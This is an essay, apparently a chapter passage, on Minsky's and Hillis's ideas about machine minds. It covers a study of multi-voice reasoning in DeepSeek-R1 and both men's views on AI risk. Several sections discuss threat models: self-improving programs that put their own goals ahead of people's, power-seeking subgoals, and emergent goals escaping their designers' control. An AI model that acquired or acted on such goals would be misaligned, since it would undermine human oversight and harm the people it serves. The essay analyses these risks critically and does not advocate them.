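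*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which cites Minsky as a forerunner, offers more interesting evidence from inside single models. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and another model trained to reason at length, and to ordinary models built on the same base networks. Another language model then checked the written reasoning for signs of conversation. After adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to include questions followed by answers, 21 points more likely to include shifts in perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five distinct voices, including a skeptic who kept rechecking assumptions.

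A model that judges text may mistake a chatty style for separate voices, so the second experiment matters more. Kim and colleagues used a tool that separates a network's activity into 32,768 components. Such tools now recover at least some of the separate influences in a network's summed signals, which Minsky argued in 1988 nobody could recognize. One component was active on words like "Oh!" in conversation. The researchers strengthened it in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and it fell to 23.8 percent when they pushed the component the other way.

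Strengthening a random conversational component helped only about four points more than strengthening a random component of another kind. So most of the gain came from this one marker of surprise, which may work simply by making the model stop and check, since checking increased sharply in the experiment. In a separate test, small models rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to produce self-questioning and changes of perspective without any training in dialogue, which suggests that this behavior is useful.

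These results fit Minsky's theory of what a mind consists of less well than they fit his advice to have more than one way of thinking about a problem. The same network produces every voice, and each voice can follow an argument and object to it, whereas Minsky's agents Builder and Wrecker are too simple to do either.

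## What Hillis thinks of machines with goals of their own

Hillis expects machines to become more intelligent than people, as Minsky did. Both thought this would probably be good, but each also described how it could go wrong. In both accounts, the danger comes from systems that pursue goals of their own.

### Why Minsky called robots our children

Minsky (1994) started from the limits of the human brain in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a Scientific American article. He cited Thomas Landauer's review of memory experiments, in which people never learned more than about two bits per second for long, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. At that rate, someone learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would store about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky thought people would add artificial parts to their brains and eventually replace them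 entirely. A mind could then run a million times faster, and half a minute would seem as long as a year.

Minsky answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children," though he did not say that they would be kind to people. These children include altered people, and he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", because people who replaced their worn-out parts would be turning themselves into machines.

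His enthusiasm came partly from a low opinion of people. He told Horgan in 1993 that humans were "dressed up chimpanzees" whose task was to create smarter beings. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* (1998), Minsky says he doesn't much like how people are now because they are "too shallow, slow, and ignorant". Anyone who likes people more than he does has more to lose in the future he describes.

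Minsky also did not assume that future machines would keep what they inherited from humans. Siegel's (2016) radio obituary, *Marvin Minsky, who pioneered artificial intelligence research, dies at age 88*, includes a recording in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggests that future machines will be part human because they will derive from us. Minsky replies that the machines might find that their human inheritance made them slow, and rewrite all the code.

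That sounds like a joke, but he had already made the serious version of the point. Minsky (1984), in the *"Society of Mind" version* of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, predicted that people would stop programming computers step by step and would simply tell them what they wanted. He saw three risks in this:

- The more freedom a machine has in choosing its methods, the more ways it has to misread a wish, and people may notice too late.
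- People deceive themselves about what they want. They imagine a single inner self with clear wishes, when their wishes are really mixed.
- The "ultimate risk" is a program that pursues goals and also makes itself more and more powerful. The "slightest accident of careless design" would then be enough for it to put its goals ahead of ours.

Minsky added that such goals might look benevolent. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, for example, the robots set out to protect people from themselves.

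### Where Hillis's optimism comes from

The motto of Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, was that it wanted to build "a machine that will be proud of us". The motto resembles Minsky's remark about children, except that the child judges the parents. It probably did not come from Minsky's article, because the company broke up in 1994, the year the article appeared. Minsky helped found the company, and the two men may have talked about machines as offspring long before the article, but neither says who thought of the idea first.

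In 2006 Hillis told MIT Technology Review that the company had failed to build a thinking machine because it ran out of time, and that it would have needed "decades, maybe lifetimes". The shorter estimate was right, since machines that can converse on almost any subject arrived about forty years after the company started.

Hillis was less sure that such machines would be good for people. He told Thiel in August 2016 that "it's only optimism" that made him expect progress, and that nothing guaranteed that something smarter would be better. He believes in slow moral progress, and quoted Martin Luther King's remark that the arc of history bends toward justice. He hoped it does so because things that agree with the truth last longer than things that don't. This argument is weak, since Hillis had just said that organizations naturally try to perpetuate themselves and gain power, which can also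 make them last.

By 2024 Hillis had better evidence for optimism, at least about the past. He told Ferriss about hiding under his school desk during atomic attack drills, about people he knew who died of smallpox, and about a time when most children were hungry. He called himself a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist. He thinks people underrate progress because bad things happen fast and good things happen slowly, and because problems are easier to imagine than solutions. When Motorola was developing the cell phone, he told his friends that they would each carry one someday, and they all said they would never want one.

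This is a fair point about most technologies, but it is less reassuring about a disaster that people could not recover from, and Hillis accepts that AI could be such a disaster. When interviewers asked for his greatest worry, he began with AI and said he did not deny that it was an existential risk for "humans as we know them". He thought it more likely that AI would help people deal with climate change, the next epidemic and the danger of nuclear war. He also thought that what is good about humans might continue in AIs.

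Hillis does not credit Minsky with this optimism in any of these interviews. He comes closest in 2006, when he says that his philosophy of AI starts with Minsky's, but he was answering a question about the Society of Mind. When he explains why he is hopeful, he talks about history and his own childhood. Some of his remarks sound like Minsky's. He told Ferriss that humans are about halfway between monkeys and what they are going to become, which recalls Minsky's remark about dressed-up chimpanzees. But Hillis said it because he was excited about the future, while Minsky was complaining about the present.

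### The conversation of August 2016

When Thiel asked what interested him most about AI, Hillis chose machines that improve themselves, which he also called the "most legitimately frightening" prospect. In ordinary machine learning, a program adjusts itself within a structure that people designed. Hillis meant machines that build new structures and learn how to learn better. Once they can do this, the speed of human understanding no longer limits their progress.

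Hillis had once expected a slower process. In *Danny Hillis, Pragmatic Visionary*, Goertzel (2001) quotes him as saying that intelligence is thousands of little things, which researchers will learn about one at a time, and that machines will gradually become more like people. Goertzel comments that this is not far from Minsky's theory. On that view, people have to understand each step before a machine can take it, which gives them time to notice problems.

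While Hillis was talking to Thiel, a design program popped up on his screen, and he used it as an example. He still had to tell the program what shapes to draw. Soon, he said, he would only have to ask for something that holds two objects apart with a certain force, and the program would find the shape. Minsky had predicted this change in 1984, and the first risk he described applies to it. The program might design a bracket that holds the objects apart as requested but blocks a cable nobody mentioned.

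Thiel then brought up Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which she said holds that learning needs goals and that humans will set them. But Hillis had just described the internet as something that nobody fully understands and nobody is in charge of designing, and she asked whether structures might develop that those goals no longer direct.

Hillis agreed and said that "we already have that problem" with organizations. The people who start a company have certain goals, but after a while the company has its own, and the same happens with charities and countries. He called these emergent goals, meaning goals that a system of many parts pursues even though no designer gave them to it. They often conflict with the goals of individual people. He said that we only partly control organizations, and that the same will probably be true of our machines.

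Thiel's summary makes Minsky sound more confident than he was. Two years before *The Society of Mind* came out, Minsky warned that machines might put their own goals first. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* describes two ways a child's goals can change. In one, which Minsky calls attachment learning, the presence of a person the child loves changes what the child wants, as well as how the child tries to get it. This is fairly close to Thiel's summary.

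The other is functional autonomy, a term from Gordon Allport, one of Minsky's professors at Harvard. A specific goal can lead to much broader subgoals. A child who wants to please somebody may begin to pursue knowledge, power or wealth, which would be just as useful for hurting that person. So people could choose a machine's first goal and still find that it seeks power. The idea also explains Hillis's companies better than his own explanation to Thiel did. A company is more likely to achieve whatever its founders wanted if it survives and grows.

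### Companies, states and the people inside them

Three years later, Hillis made this comparison the subject of a talk, *Emergences*, which Edge published on 4 September (Hillis, 2019). He asked how simple things, interacting in large numbers, turn into something more complicated. He said he had no answer but saw a repeated pattern. Chemicals organized themselves into cells, cells into bodies, and people into societies. At each stage the system developed a separate part for handling information, such as DNA in cells, neurons in animals, and writing and then computers in societies.

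Hillis gives companies and nation states as examples of the next stage. He considers them intelligences made of both technology and people, superhuman in some ways and dumb in others. He thinks people fail to recognize them because they expect AI to look like an artificial person. Hillis also points out that most large-scale AI works for companies and, increasingly, for states. A runaway AI would therefore be the brain of a company or state that already has goals, rather than a creature on its own.

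Hillis thought no single group controls a company, whether founders, shareholders, employees or customers. He relied on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. As he put it, a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls. If a company can get into a thousand kinds of trouble and its head has ten possible responses, at least one response has to serve for a hundred or more kinds, and it is unlikely to suit them all.

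The law is a good reason to think that no individual can steer everything a large company does. But a court can still stop a company by dissolving it, without understanding all its business. Minsky's theory includes a supervisor of this simpler kind, which he calls a B-brain. This part of the brain can recognize signs of confusion in another part, such as pointless repetition, without understanding how that part works.

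The best objection to the comparison is that companies consist of people, who can ignore a cruel or stupid order, report it or resign. Hillis had conceded part of this in 2016, when Thiel suggested studying large organizations to learn how to direct machines. Hillis said we have to influence organizations with leadership, persuasion and incentives because they consist of people. Some of these tools might work on machines, he said, but machines would also need different ones.

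After this large concession, the comparison can still show that a system may acquire goals its makers did not choose, but it helps much less in deciding what to do about it. In 2019 Hillis nevertheless argued that people should stop worrying about hypothetical machines and work out how to build something like the laws of robotics into companies. He thought this ought to be easier. But if companies and machines need different tools, success with companies might not help much with machines.

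His talk also contains a partial answer to the objection. Employees could once set aside a policy that was unkind or made no sense. Now software applies the policy, and employees often cannot solve a customer's problem even if they want to. Hillis gave no figures, but if he is right, companies are losing the human judgment that made them different from machines.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was in the audience, agreed that companies and states have goals of their own but doubted that this was new. She said such organizations had existed since industrialization, and in that time people had become healthier and better able to get what they wanted. Hillis replied that the balance of power was tipping. He said the East India Company could not check that everybody followed a policy, but Google can. Gopnik answered that Josiah Wedgwood's pottery works had done that in the eighteenth century.

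Hillis eventually explained that by "now" he meant the whole period since the railroad and the telegraph. This removed most of the disagreement, but it also weakened his case, because a change that has been under way for nearly two centuries is not much reason for alarm today. Seth Lloyd, another participant, had a better reply to Gopnik. He said that life expectancy, nutrition and height in England fell between 1730 and 1850, as people left the countryside for the factories. If so, the gains came too late for many who lived through the change.

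Hillis sounded both gloomy and hopeful by the end. He said that companies now have more political power than individuals and that there was no turning back. But he thought a cell is generally better off inside a body, even though it has to give up reproducing for itself. "That's a lot," said the physicist Frank Wilczek. The comparison is not very comforting, since a healthy body kills many of its own cells every day.

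### When a pattern is a goal

Hillis's companies resemble Minsky's society of agents in that the whole does something no part intends. Builder makes towers although none of its agents knows what a tower is, and a company may seek power although nobody in it set out to give it any. Minsky applied similar thinking to groups of people in 1994, when he called cultures "super-persons" and said we should be wary of any that get locked into forms that resist further growth. Hillis worries about almost the opposite, that companies grow too well.

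Unlike Minsky's agents, the people in the companies Hillis describes can understand what the whole company is doing and object to it, so these companies can't help explain how a mind arises from mindless parts.

Minsky would also have wanted to know how a goal emerges. In *Parts and Wholes*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, he complains about people who call something "holistic" or a "gestalt" when they cannot explain it. He suspects such words "anesthetize a sense of ignorance". Nobody finds it mysterious that a wall is more than a set of bricks, because we can explain how gravity and the neighboring bricks hold each brick in place. He thought questions about personalities and cultures would have similar answers once people knew enough about how minds work.

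He does not mention "emergence" there, but the complaint applies to anyone who uses it as an explanation. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) uses the verb "emerge" to deny that thinking emerges directly from a few basic principles. He allowed, however, that a name can help by drawing attention to a mystery. Hillis mostly uses "emergence" this way, and he told his audience he wished he could be more precise.

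Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the same meeting, came closer to an explanation. A small restaurant wants to make money and survive, but it does not try to control how restaurants are regulated. A huge chain can do that, and it can influence customers through advertising. As a company grows, controlling its surroundings becomes possible and worth the expense. Axelrod's example explains a new goal by how the company interacts with its surroundings, which is the kind of explanation Minsky asked for.

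In the glossary, Minsky also defines a goal as a description of an imagined final state. The description is held inside what he calls a difference-engine, an agency whose actions tend to make the present state more like the one described. A thermostat is a very simple case, with the temperature setting as the description. The definition suggests that we can test for a goal by finding the description, then disturbing the system and seeing whether it acts to return to the described state.

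One of Hillis's examples probably fails this test. He said that conspiracy groups flourished on Facebook because of its business model, although nobody at the company had decided that they should. This is a pattern, but nothing in his account suggests that any part of Facebook contained a description of a world with more conspiracy theorists, or would have tried to bring the groups back if they had left.

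A company's revenue target easily passes this test, because managers compare it with the accounts and act on the difference. But it did not emerge, because people wrote it. Tom Griffiths, who studies how people and machines learn, explained at the meeting how such an ordinary goal can cause new harm. People may discover what was wrong with an objective only when a technology company pursues it much more effectively than earlier companies did.

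The drive to survive and gain power is a better candidate for an emergent goal. Founders need not write it down, and companies do resist threats to their existence, often in several ways. Minsky's definition allows for this, since he says that a person's agencies may have goals the person is unaware of. The description of the goal might be spread across the plans of many managers, each defending one department.

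AI researchers need the same distinction. Kim and colleagues saw small models develop a new pattern of questioning themselves. But the researchers had chosen the aim by rewarding correct answers, and the self-questioning helped the models achieve it. To show that a model had acquired a goal of its own, they would have to find it pursuing some other result even after that result stopped earning a reward, and trying new methods when they blocked the old ones.

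### "The Songs of Eden"

Hillis also has an older idea about AI, in which machines get their intelligence from people. He published it in 1988 as a story called "The Songs of Eden", and retold it to Ferriss in December 2024. In the story, some monkeys liked to copy one another's grunts. The grunts had no particular meaning, but they revealed a monkey's mood, so monkeys evolved brains that were better at telling the sounds apart. These songs evolved too, because monkeys repeated the catchy ones, and songs that helped the monkeys were more likely to last. Over time the songs became human culture and the monkeys became people. A human mind, on this account, is a partnership between the monkeys and the songs.

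Hillis predicted that AI might develop in the same way. Engineers would build powerful enough machines and then "infect them with human culture". He did not know where the culture would come from, because there was no large public store of writing that a computer could read. The internet later provided one, and language models learned from it. He concludes that today's AI is "human intelligence on an artificial substrate". He thinks other kinds of intelligence are possible, and he is most interested in those that nobody can yet imagine.

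The story is a good description of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human-written text. It leaves out the later stage, in which a model tries many answers and keeps the habits that earn rewards. Some of those habits, and some of the model's aims, may not come from any human text. Hillis thought in 2024 that the models were mostly imitating, like his granddaughter, who can chat with an electrician by repeating phrases she has heard. He expected them to get beyond this soon, and they have. Models have now proved theorems that no person had managed to prove.

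Hillis told Ferriss that making intelligence may be easier than understanding it, and that this was part of what he had predicted in "The Songs of Eden". Minsky said in 1998 that his goal was to make machines that can think "by understanding how people think", but engineers have since built very capable machines without a theory of how people think or a full account of how the machines do.
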